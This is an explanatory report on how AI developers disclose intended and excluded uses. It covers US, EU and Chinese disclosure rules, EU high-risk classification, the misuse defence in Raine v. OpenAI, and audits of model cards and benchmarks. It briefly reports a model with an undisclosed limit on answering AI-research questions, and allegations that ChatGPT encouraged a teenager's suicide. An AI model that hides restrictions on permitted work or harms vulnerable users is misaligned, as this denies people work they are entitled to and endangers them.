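The developer of version 2.1 wrote its entries to help customers, but governments also require some of this information. California, the EU and China already make developers disclose what their models or services are for, and New York will from January 2027. None of these laws would clearly force the developer to publish how many of version 2.1's drafts contained a wrong date. But in the EU, what a company writes about intended and excluded uses also helps determine its legal duties, and an exclusion may have no legal effect if it appears in the wrong place.

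### What developers have to disclose

| Rule | What it covers on use | Who can read it | What it leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Intended uses, and generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use | The public | What an intended use is, and how much detail to give |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same two fields | The public | The same, unless the state's regulator makes rules |
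| EU AI Act, Annexes XI and XII, since August 2025 | Intended tasks, the types of system into which the model "can be integrated", and acceptable-use policies | Regulators, and companies building on the model | Whether "can" means possible, advisable or allowed |
| G7 code of conduct (2023) and Seoul commitments (2024), both voluntary | Domains of appropriate and inappropriate use | The public | How wide a domain is, and who judges what is appropriate |
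| China's generative AI measures, Article 10, since August 2023 | The people, occasions and purposes that a service suits | The public | Whether to name anything the service doesn't suit |

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It can do this in its model card or system card. The act defines "property" and "model weight" but not "intended uses", so an invented two-line entry would probably comply:

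> Intended uses: general-purpose assistance with text, code and images. Restrictions: see our usage policy.

Some developers already write entries much like this. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill doesn't prescribe any particular standards for the disclosures.

Enforcement is also weak on this point. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just over that threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The act's ban on materially false or misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and, for these large developers, about their own safety frameworks. A developer that advertised a model for tutoring after it failed every tutoring test would not break that ban, though it might break general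 consumer law.

The report must also list the languages the model supports, which may help the housing office more than either field on use. If the developer lists Polish, the office can check that specific claim against its own emails. If not, the office at least knows that it can't count on the developer's support for Polish.

The scope of "generally applicable restrictions" is less clear. Claude Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research applied to every customer, so it was arguably general. But a developer could argue that the field covers only restrictions on what customers are allowed to do, and this limit restricted the model's answers. A developer that keeps a model for its own staff needs no transparency report, because under the act a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to someone else.

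New York may end up with a more precise rule than California. The fields listed in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a summary for the insurance industry, match California's. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that amendments signed in March 2026 gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which it could use to specify how detailed an intended use has to be. Congress could also override both states. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thinks a federal bill that would do so is harmful on balance for that reason, although its safety rules are, in his view, the best yet proposed at federal level.

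The EU requires the provider to keep one file for regulators, with the contents listed in Annex XI (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), and another for companies that build the model into their own products, with the contents listed on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page. The provider doesn't have to show either file to the public. The two annexes have nearly identical wording on use, and the weakest part is "can be integrated", because a programmer can integrate a language model into almost anything, including a system for deciding who gets a flat.

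The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide from July 2025, includes a form for these files. A provider may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, and either the systems that suit the model or those that don't. The form's examples of intended uses include translation, programming assistance and customer support. A provider could complete the form by describing only intended uses and suitable systems and attaching its usage policy. A supplier to the housing office would then never learn that the model is bad at adding up long accounts.

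That supplier has a better argument under Article 53 of the Act, which requires the file for other companies to give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The words "a general-purpose tool" hardly do that. But no regulator has yet settled how much detail is enough, and there is no official technical standard. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by then. The Commission points providers to the Code instead, but following the Code doesn't bring the legal presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

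The voluntary G7 and Seoul commitments are broader in one respect, because they cover inappropriate uses, which can include uses nobody forbids, such as adding up long accounts with version 2.1. A company that took their wording seriously would therefore list the faults it had found as well as its prohibitions. China's Article 10 comes closest to describing a deployment context, because it covers people and occasions and applies to services offered to the public, but a statement as general as "for adults, at home and at work, for writing" would seem to satisfy it.

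### When a stated purpose changes a provider's duties

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties, such as risk management and human oversight, on high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it has a safety role in certain regulated products or if its intended purpose appears on the Act's list of sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives sorting CVs, scoring exams and credit scoring as examples. Developers have to classify the systems they sell, such as chat assistants, but not models they supply on their own.

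The definition of intended purpose is therefore important. It covers both the use itself and "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider gives in its manual, marketing or other statements. If the system is high-risk, the intended purpose is also among the first items in the technical file, according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page.

This definition suits a product with one job. For products with many, the Commission proposed an interpretation in May 2026, in paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It works like this:

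1. Read everything the provider publishes or agrees with customers, including the contract, terms of service, usage policy and advertising.
2. Ask whether these materials present the system as broadly applicable.
3. If they do, ask whether they consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses.
4. If they don't, treat the intended purpose as including high-risk uses, especially where the system could feasibly perform them and people can be expected to try.
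5. Disregard an exclusion that the provider merely asserts, for example in the terms of service, if its examples or marketing effectively provide for or promote the excluded use.

Two invented products show how this might turn out. Harbour's website describes it as follows:

> Harbour is one assistant for your whole organisation. It drafts contracts, answers customers, shortlists job applicants and plans budgets.

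Clause 14 of Harbour's terms of service forbids customers to use it "for any high-risk purpose under the EU AI Act". The second product, Tenant Reply, has the same description on its website, in its manual and in its contract:

> Tenant Reply drafts answers to tenants' emails about repairs, rent payments and appointments. A housing officer checks and sends each draft. It is not for deciding or advising on who qualifies for housing, benefits or a lower rent. Tenant Reply passes emails about these subjects to an officer without drafting an answer.

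| Question | Harbour | Tenant Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is the presentation broad? | Yes: "your whole organisation" | No: three subjects in one kind of office |
| Do the materials consistently exclude high-risk uses? | No: only clause 14 does | Yes: the same limits appear everywhere |
| Are high-risk uses feasible and foreseeable? | Yes: it can read a CV, and personnel departments will ask it to | Less so: tenants will ask about eligibility, but it drafts no answer |
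| Does the marketing promote an excluded use? | Yes: shortlisting applicants | No |
| Likely classification | High-risk | Not high-risk |

Deleting "shortlists job applicants" from the website wouldn't be enough for Harbour's supplier, because the remaining description would still cover a whole organisation, including its personnel department. The draft calls for the provider to describe limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials. Clause 14 isn't concrete, since a branch manager is unlikely to know which purposes are high-risk. "Not for recruiting, promoting or assessing staff" would be better. The supplier would have to repeat that line in the manual and on the website, with similar lines for exams, credit and the other listed uses.

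The supplier also could not solve the problem by adding that a recruiter makes the final decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the key question for recruitment tools is whether the system materially influences decisions about people. If recruiters rely on its scores or rankings, it will typically be high-risk. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, from a German law firm, warns that a "human in the loop" is not enough.

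The supplier could instead reduce what the recruitment feature does. A system for a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence the outcome, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. DLA Piper's examples are finding duplicate documents and planning interviews. The supplier would have to document its reasons and register the system, and it couldn't use this exception if the system profiled people.

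Tenant Reply's position is safer, but one sales demonstration could change that. If a salesperson showed a council how the product could rank a waiting list by need, this would contradict the manual, and the council might reasonably believe the salesperson. The supplier therefore has to brief its sales staff as carefully as it words its contract.

The hardest case is a general assistant whose terms exclude recruitment by name and whose advertising doesn't mention it. The provider can say that it has excluded the use and that its advertising doesn't contradict the exclusion. A regulator can answer that advertising an assistant that "helps with anything" effectively provides for recruitment, so an exclusion in one document isn't consistent with the rest. The regulator's reading better fits the demand for coherence across all materials, but the draft doesn't settle the point. Many consumer chatbots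 are probably close to this case.

An exclusion with legal effect is valuable to a provider because it moves a foreseeable use out of the intended purpose and into reasonably foreseeable misuse. Providers of high-risk systems must address such misuse in their risk management, but a provider whose system has no high-risk purpose doesn't have that duty. A provider can therefore remove the main legal reason to study how people misuse its product by wording its documents well. This is a reason to insist on evidence that the exclusion changes what users do, which the draft only partly requires. Tenant Reply's refusal to draft answers about eligibility is such evidence, unlike a line in a brochure.

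### Whether the user or the provider fixes the purpose

DLA Piper's clients regularly ask whether assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk, since users can apply them to almost anything. The firm answers that the user determines the specific use and therefore defines the intended purpose in the legal sense. It finds that the draft guidelines largely confirm this, but concedes that paragraph 12 effectively creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes unless the provider has clearly excluded them.

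The Act's definition refers to the use "intended by the provider" and draws on documents that the provider supplies, although there is a fair case for putting the responsibility on the user. An employer that pastes 200 CVs into a chatbot knows what it is using the chatbot for, and the provider may not. The employer can also check the ranking, tell applicants about it and stop. Smith (2026) summarises paragraph 12 in the title *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* and observes that the paragraph changes the assumptions some have made about general-purpose assistants.

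Article 25 connects the two positions, because it lets someone other than the original provider take on a provider's duties. A company takes them on when it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. DLA Piper relies on Article 25 when it says users may assume these duties.

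If the housing office reconfigures Tenant Reply to decide which tenants qualify for a lower rent, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the purpose to one the supplier excluded in every document. If the same office uses Harbour to shortlist job applicants, it hasn't changed the purpose, because the supplier advertised Harbour for that use. The change-of-purpose rule wouldn't apply anyway, because it covers only systems that weren't already high-risk, and Harbour was high-risk from the start under paragraph 12. Its supplier therefore keeps the provider's duties, and the office has only the lighter duties of a deployer.

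DLA Piper's reading therefore holds for systems with an effective exclusion, but if the Commission keeps paragraph 12, the reading will not hold for systems without one, which are the systems the firm's clients were asking about.

An exclusion can also limit what the original provider has to share under Article 25. When a new company takes over as provider, the original one normally has to cooperate and share the information its successor needs. It doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The housing office would then have to write a full technical file on a product it didn't build, without the supplier's documentation. A large bank might manage this, but a housing office would probably have to stop. The exclusion is meant to prevent such uses, but someone in the office would have to know about the rule before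 switching the feature on. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

The wording of paragraph 12 could still change. The draft came out on 19 May 2026, more than three months late, and the consultation on it closed on 23 July. The European Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final version won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. Market surveillance authorities will probably follow it anyway, so ignoring it would be a considerable risk for a provider.

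Providers have time to correct their documents. An amendment to the Act, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed the duties for listed uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's timeline. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. Harbour's supplier therefore has about a year to decide whether to sell a recruitment tool.

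### How medical regulators read a maker's intent

Regulators of medical devices faced the same problem long before chatbots. Devices sold for diagnosis must meet much stricter rules than products sold for general wellbeing, so some makers have a reason to say their product is for wellbeing.

In the UK, a device's intended purpose comes from the maker's labelling, instructions and promotional materials, much as in the EU AI Act. In 2023, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guidance on how to write an intended purpose for software, asking makers to describe what the software does, which patients it is for, who will operate it and in what setting. A developer could use the same headings in a model card. The agency doesn't accept a general disclaimer such as "this is not a medical device" when the maker makes medical claims elsewhere. An app marketed as able to tell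 people whether a mole is cancerous would be a medical device even if it carried that disclaimer.

The US rule, section 801.4 of the Food and Drug Administration's device regulations, defines intended use by the maker's "objective intent". The agency can infer this intent from labels, advertisements, what sales representatives say, the product's design and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it. Under a limit added in 2021, if a device is already authorised for one use, the agency won't conclude that the maker intends another solely because the maker knows that doctors use it that way.

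Paragraph 12 has no such limit. If a provider presents its system broadly, foreseeable high-risk uses can be counted among its purposes, even if the provider doesn't want them. This is stricter than the American limit, which protects makers whose devices have already been through the rules for a stated use, so any other use can be judged against an official label. The provider of a general assistant writes its own label, which nobody has to approve. If regulators copied the American limit for such assistants, a provider could describe its product vaguely and disclaim whatever people did with it.

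### OpenAI's misuse defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

In American courts, the value of an exclusion may depend on lawsuits over past harm. The best-known test case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Their claims include wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Carrier Management (2025).

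OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing on 25 November 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that OpenAI listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" among the possible causes of the death. PC Gamer quotes another part of the filing, in which OpenAI pointed out that its terms of use require people to follow its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI thus used a list of prohibited uses as a defence against a claim that its product was dangerous.

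OpenAI also made arguments that don't depend on its terms. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. A jury that accepted these points might find that ChatGPT didn't cause his death, regardless of the usage policy.

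The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and found it amazing that OpenAI would accuse Raine of violating its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". An exclusion addressed to users assumes that the user decides how to use the product, but in a long conversation the product's own answers influence what the user does next. If a chatbot continues a conversation that its terms forbid, the user may reasonably conclude that the conversation is allowed.

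The defence has a legal weakness too. In California, misuse frees a maker from product liability only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it, and it is therefore treated as the sole cause of the harm. Companies rarely prohibit a use they haven't foreseen, so by naming self-harm in its policy, OpenAI gave its opponents evidence that it expected some users to discuss it. A jury may still assign part of the fault to a user, which would reduce the damages without defeating the claim. But a developer that hopes to rely on its exclusions should expect a court to ask what it did to enforce them, since they show that it knew about the danger.

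As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge agreed to coordinate 12 such lawsuits and paused them until a trial judge took over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) includes Raine's case in the group. At a July hearing, the families' lawyers expected the number of suits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last years. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the families' lead lawyers, according to MLex.

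On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate lawsuits accusing OpenAI of making unfounded claims, many of them to parents, that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states also object to the description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and count the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings as part of a façade of safety. An age rating states who the intended users are, and parents are likely to see it. OpenAI's usage policy may not help much against this charge, because the states are relying on what the company told the public, and few parents will have read the policy.

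## What audits of model documentation have found

Most developers who publish a model card describe the model's intended uses, but far fewer describe uses that are out of scope. Researchers have found this pattern in samples ranging from 10 to 32,000 cards. However, counting completed sections doesn't establish whether the entries are true or whether anyone changes their plans after reading them.

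### Counts of public model cards

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest count of model cards. On 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, but they accounted for about 90% of downloads. The researchers identified the cards' sections by searching headings and text for keywords. For four of the sections, they used software to group similar sentences and labelled the groups by hand.

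Of the model cards audited, 74.3% had a section on training and 17.4% had one on limitations. Among the "uses" sections that developers had filled in, 58.2% described the model's function, but only 8.1% warned against misapplications such as use in high-stakes decisions. That figure excludes cards without a uses section, so the share of all cards with such a warning in that section was even lower. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 44.6% of uses sections included a warning.

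After allowing for the type of model, Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards with a limitations section fell by about 0.28 percentage points a week, and the share with a uses section by about 0.07. Sections on environmental impact became more common, but 85% of them were standard text inserted by two automatic training tools. Developers had no such help with the uses section. In a user study at Hugging Face, the uses and limitations sections were the hardest to write.

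A keyword search can't show whether a developer based a warning on a test or copied it from another model card. The count is also four years old, and most of the models in it performed a single task.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, looked at 100 newer cards from the same website and rated each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Roughly 60% of the cards covered out-of-scope use, compared with over 90% for the model's architecture. The 60% can't be compared directly with the 8% from three years earlier, which was a share of uses sections rather than whole cards. Mamirov and colleagues also say little about how they chose the 100 cards or who rated them. Their more useful finding is that information about usage appeared under 97 different headings, so a housing office comparing ten cards can't just look for the same heading in each.

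Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, closely read ten model cards and marked 43 ethical requirements as present or absent in each. They drew five cards at random from 22 that earlier studies had praised, and five from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Almost all the cards gave intended uses, but fewer discussed limitations or inappropriate uses. One ruled out fact-checking, and another autonomous decisions. Because half the sample came from praised cards, the average card is probably worse. One author did most of the coding in each round. The marks also don't measure detail, so the phrase "for research" counts the same as a page of tested tasks.

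Long model cards can also omit out-of-scope uses. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* started with the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face and kept only English cards of at least 1,000 words, with at most one per organisation. Further filtering left 48 cards. All of them gave intended uses, but 14 didn't say who the intended users were and 19 listed no out-of-scope uses.

These studies used very different methods, so their agreement is fairly convincing. The most likely explanation is that developers need to describe a model's purpose to attract users, but they can honestly rule out a use only if the model failed a test or they admit that nobody ran one. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers may see the cards merely as marketing tools.

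### Scores for the largest developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports on their own flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their reports, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

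Five indicators cover the acceptable use policy: who may use the model, which uses the developer allows or forbids, how it enforces the policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules differ by region. Another five cover usage data, including how much people use the model, where they use it, and for what purposes. The table converts the published percentages into points.

| Developer | Use policy, out of 5 | Usage data, out of 5 |
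|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | 3 |
| Writer | 4 | 5 |
| IBM | 4 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 4 | 1 |
| Amazon | 4 | 1 |
| Google | 4 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 3 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral | 3 | 0 |
| xAI | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 0 |

All 13 companies got the points for permitted users and permitted uses. These indicators cover what a company allows, not what its model does well, so the scores are not directly comparable with the much weaker results from Hugging Face.

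The companies' scores differ on the other three policy indicators. Meta earned only the two points that every company got, and none for explaining how or how often it enforces its rules. Only Anthropic earned all five points.

A developer with a high usage-data score may know very little about how people actually use its models, because the index can give a point to a developer that admits it lacks some information and names whoever holds it. Writer got full marks for usage data, yet Wan and colleagues report that no company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. They also note that Writer and IBM, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed that they lack information from deployers about how people use their models. Such disclosures are still useful, because a safety assessor who reads them knows to ask the deployers.

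The index is stricter about vague answers than it used to be. Earlier editions would give a point for describing a language model as capable of "text generation". The 2025 edition requires developers to list the capabilities they specifically worked on in the later stages of training, and seven companies did so. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), OpenAI also gets zero for saying that it prepares its training data with "rigorous filtering". The sample answer beside it lists six specific steps. An auditor could likewise give no credit for "a wide range of use cases" until the developer names some.

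The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which that year's edition describes as a reversal of earlier progress. Some companies stopped disclosing certain information, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged, so the fall isn't good evidence that statements about use got worse. The edition covers flagship models as of May 2025, before GPT-5 was released.

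Total scores may not show whether a developer has stated a model's intended and out-of-scope uses. xAI scored 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index, one of the two lowest results. In the same month, Mamirov and colleagues gave it about 80%, among the highest scores in their study. They had used language models to find and rate documentation on 50 models, for under $3 in total. They gave the most weight to safety tests and severe risks, whereas a third of the Stanford index concerns training data, computing power and other inputs. Intended use is worth 10 of the 100 points in their scheme, including three for out-of-scope use, so a developer could leave that whole section blank and still score 90.

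### Cards written by a language model

Developers find these sections hard to write, so they may want to give the job to a language model. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* used Google's Gemini models to test two ways of doing this on the 48 models. One tool rearranged each existing card under standard headings. The other wrote a new card from the model's files, such as its settings, code and research paper. It was instructed to cite a source for every piece of information and to write "Insufficient information" where the files didn't contain enough.

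The second tool filled in the primary intended uses for all 48 models. It left the intended users blank in 13 cards and the out-of-scope uses blank in 16, slightly fewer gaps than in the human-written cards. The researchers then withheld the research paper for the 26 models that had one. Without it, the tool still filled in the intended uses in all 26 cards, but it left the intended users blank in 20 and the out-of-scope uses blank in 19.

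Some of those entries may be fair guesses. A model whose settings show that it turns sound into text is probably meant for transcribing speech, but the settings can't show whether anyone tested it on phone calls from frightened tenants. In one card, the tool attributed a language specialisation to a model based only on its name. Because the entry is worded confidently and appears in the right place, a reader could easily assume that the developer had decided on that purpose and tested the model for it.

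*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* reports that 26 of the 48 generated cards contained no errors and that the others had one to three faulty sections. About 60% of the errors misreported a source, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset, and about 23% were claims that the sources didn't support. These figures are less reliable than they look because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the cards, also judged them, and nobody checked the flagged errors by hand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the other judge, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. The researchers counted errors per card, so the figures don't show how often the intended-use entries were wrong.

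The generated cards were also close in meaning to the human-written ones, with an average similarity of 0.9, where 1 means practically identical. This similarity is evidence that the generated cards were accurate only if the human-written cards were accurate.

The rearranging tool had an easier task because it was instructed not to add anything. It still added or expanded intended users in 15 of the 48 cards, often with a list such as "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". The researchers consider such additions low-risk because they are vague and easy to correct. This seems to understate the risk in an intended-use section. A housing office that reads "businesses" there may reasonably conclude that the developer thinks the model suits organisations like it, when the developer never said so.

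Newer models would surely copy fewer figures wrongly, but they can't supply the result of a test that nobody ran. A developer could make automatic drafting safer by having the tool print the supporting test beside each use, or "no test found" if it finds none. Without this rule, automatic drafting would also make it uninformative for auditors to count completed fields, because the software would fill in every one.

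### Whether readers act on a card

In the best-known experiment on the effect of model cards, Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models that had no card, or one of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote a new card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team published them in two batches in November 2022 and compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

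In the first batch, of 26 models, average weekly downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as for the comparison models. In the second batch, of 16, they rose by 29% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 47%). The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through it too. With such small groups, chance is at least as good an explanation for the difference between batches.

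Even a clear rise in downloads wouldn't show that people had used the models more sensibly, because an effective out-of-scope list should deter some people from downloading a model. For example, if a speech model's card listed poor performance on Scottish accents, an advice line in Glasgow should choose another model, which would lower the download count.

Other studies have involved readers more directly. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* describes one by Crisan and colleagues, who interviewed ten AI specialists and then had 20 analysts without that expertise try an interactive model card. The aim was to see whether it was easier to use and more effective than the standard kind. However, people trying out a prototype for researchers may read more carefully than someone choosing a model at work.

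Readers also have to find the information before they can act on it. When Wan and colleagues compiled reports on the six companies that hadn't submitted their own, they ran an AI agent alongside their human search. The agent found relevant material that the human team had missed on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators per company. Most of it concerned what happens after release, the part of the index that covers use policies and usage data. The human team had spent weeks searching, so a housing officer with only an afternoon would miss much more.

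None of these studies checked whether people who had read a model's exclusions then avoided the excluded uses. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give two groups of buyers the same model and the same ten possible jobs for it, show only one group the out-of-scope list, and count how many in each group chose an excluded job. If the list cut that share from 40% to 20%, about 80 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Until someone runs such a test, a developer shouldn't assume in a safety argument that a written exclusion keeps people away from a use.

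### Checking one card in an hour

An auditor can look for most of these faults without special tools. Ideally, two people should check separately and then compare notes, because even the Stanford index's scorers initially disagreed on 138 of 1,300 judgements. They should list each failure rather than add up a total, for the reason illustrated by xAI's two scores.

| Minutes | What to do | The failure behind it |
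|---|---|---|
| 5 | Collect every statement about use from the card and the pages it links to. | Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 headings. |
| 5 | Cross out any purpose that would fit every model of the same type. | Earlier editions of the index gave credit for "text generation". |
| 5 | Find the intended users, and name one group that the description leaves out. | 14 of 48 long cards named no users. |
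| 10 | List the out-of-scope uses. Cross out those that only a dishonest person would try. | 19 of the 48 listed none, while all 13 companies in the index got credit for their rules on permitted uses. |
| 15 | Pick three stated uses and look for a test of each. | A language model filled in the uses for 26 models without seeing their papers. |
| 5 | Compare two figures in the card with the sources it cites. | Most of the errors flagged in generated cards misreported a source. |
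| 5 | Take the worst limitation in the card and see whether any exclusion or advice follows from it. | Puhlfürß and colleagues found that cards acknowledged risks superficially and seldom told users how to deal with them. |
| 5 | Find out how the developer enforces its restrictions, and how often. | Meta got no points for either in Wan and colleagues' index. |
| 5 | Look for figures on what people actually use the model for, or an admission that the developer has none. | The 13 companies averaged 25% on usage data. |

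The auditor spends the most time searching for tests because a well-written card can pass most of the other checks without any evidence to support it. If the auditor finds no test for any of the three uses, the next step is to write to the developer to ask for one. An hour is enough to find out whether a test exists, but judging whether it resembles the stated use takes longer.

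## Matching stated uses to test results and actual use

An auditor who finds a test for a stated use still has to judge whether the test resembles that use and covers enough cases. The auditor also needs to know how people use the model. A developer may advertise video analysis with only one test to support it, or may leave medical questions off its list of stated uses even though people regularly ask them.

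### A table of uses and tests

The auditor can start with a table that has a row for each stated use and a column for each test. The auditor marks a cell "close" if the test has much the same inputs, outputs and tools as the use, and "part" if it covers only some of them. If a row is empty, the tests provide no evidence for that use. An empty column is less serious, though it may mean that the developer forgot to state a use.

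Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash suits this exercise because it reports results on about 20 benchmarks and lists four uses. The table below shows the model's scores on eight of those benchmarks. The last row comes from the launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash*, where Google also offers the model to individuals as a "24/7 personal agent". The marks are based on the card's short descriptions of the tests, so someone who had read the test questions might change a few.

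| Stated use | FrontierCode 1.1 (43.6%) | DeepSWE v1.1 (65.3%) | Terminal-bench 3.0 (14.9%) | OSWorld-2.0 (47.9%) | AutomationBench (30.4%) | Harvey LAB-AA (90.7%) | GDP.pdf (34.0%) | LVBench (85.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | close | close | part | – | – | – | – | – |
| Agentic workflows | – | part | close | close | part | part | – | – |
| Enterprise workflows | – | – | – | part | close | part | part | – |
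| Complex video reasoning | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | part |
| Personal agent (launch post) | – | – | part | part | – | – | – | – |

Coding is the best-supported use, with one test of production code and another of long software projects. The enterprise row has less support than its number of tests suggests, because two of them cover only legal work and reading PDF documents. The model's score of 90.7% on legal workflows is weak evidence that it can handle other enterprise tasks, such as running a payroll.

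How capable the model appears at agentic work depends heavily on the test. It scored 85.8% on Terminal-bench 2.1 and 14.9% on version 3.0. Google reported both scores, but a developer that wanted to look good could have reported only the higher one.

Video has the least support, a single test of how well the model understands long videos. The score rose only from 84.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 85.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, yet Google DeepMind had not listed video among the uses of 3.6 Flash. The change may reflect a new feature, since the 3.7 Flash card mentions support for agentic video understanding, but the card doesn't name a test of that feature. The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, published twenty days later, omits video from its examples. Both cards introduce their lists with "some use cases include", so the omission doesn't show that Google advises against using 3.8 Flash for video.

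Some tests match no stated use. The model scored 82.1% on LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks, but the card doesn't mention research. Google may have only wanted to compare the model with its rivals, or it may expect biologists to use it.

The safety results are harder to place in the table because the card reports them only as changes from the previous model and doesn't separate them by use. On one automated test of text safety, Gemini 3.7 Flash did 1.17 percentage points worse. If the old failure rate was 1%, failures more than doubled, but if it was 20%, they rose by only about 6%. Google's reviewers found little to worry about, as with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but a deployer would still need the starting rate to judge the change.

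The auditor should also record how the developer ran each test. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* lists a score of 73.0% on Terminal-bench 2.1 for the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, while the model card lists 78.0%. The newer model's improvement is 12.1 points in the guide and 7.8 in the card. Different test settings could explain this. Google (2026) noted that it tested Gemini 3.5 Flash through its API with default sampling settings unless it indicated otherwise. Such notes let a deployer check whether its own set-up matches.

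A deployer can avoid having uses with no matching test results by starting from its own uses and then choosing the tests. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) proposes a four-stage method for building a custom assessment around an organisation's own objectives.

### Whether a test resembles the use

Researchers discuss this problem as one of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice exam on housing law measures knowledge of the law, so a high score is poor evidence that a model will copy the plumber's appointment correctly into a letter. A result has external validity if it carries over to other people and settings. A developer might find few errors when testing with real letters from a London property firm, but tenants in an Irish city may write about different rules and in a different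 style. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also uses content validity, which requires a test to cover all the relevant parts of its subject. A test of replies about repairs and appointments would lack content validity if the stated use also included rent.

Public benchmarks are often weak on these points. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Many reused easily available material, which can distort results. The review gives the example of a school mathematics exam taken without calculators. Examiners choose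 numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score wouldn't predict how it handles larger ones. A developer that relied on this exam might not discover that its model is bad at adding up long rent accounts.

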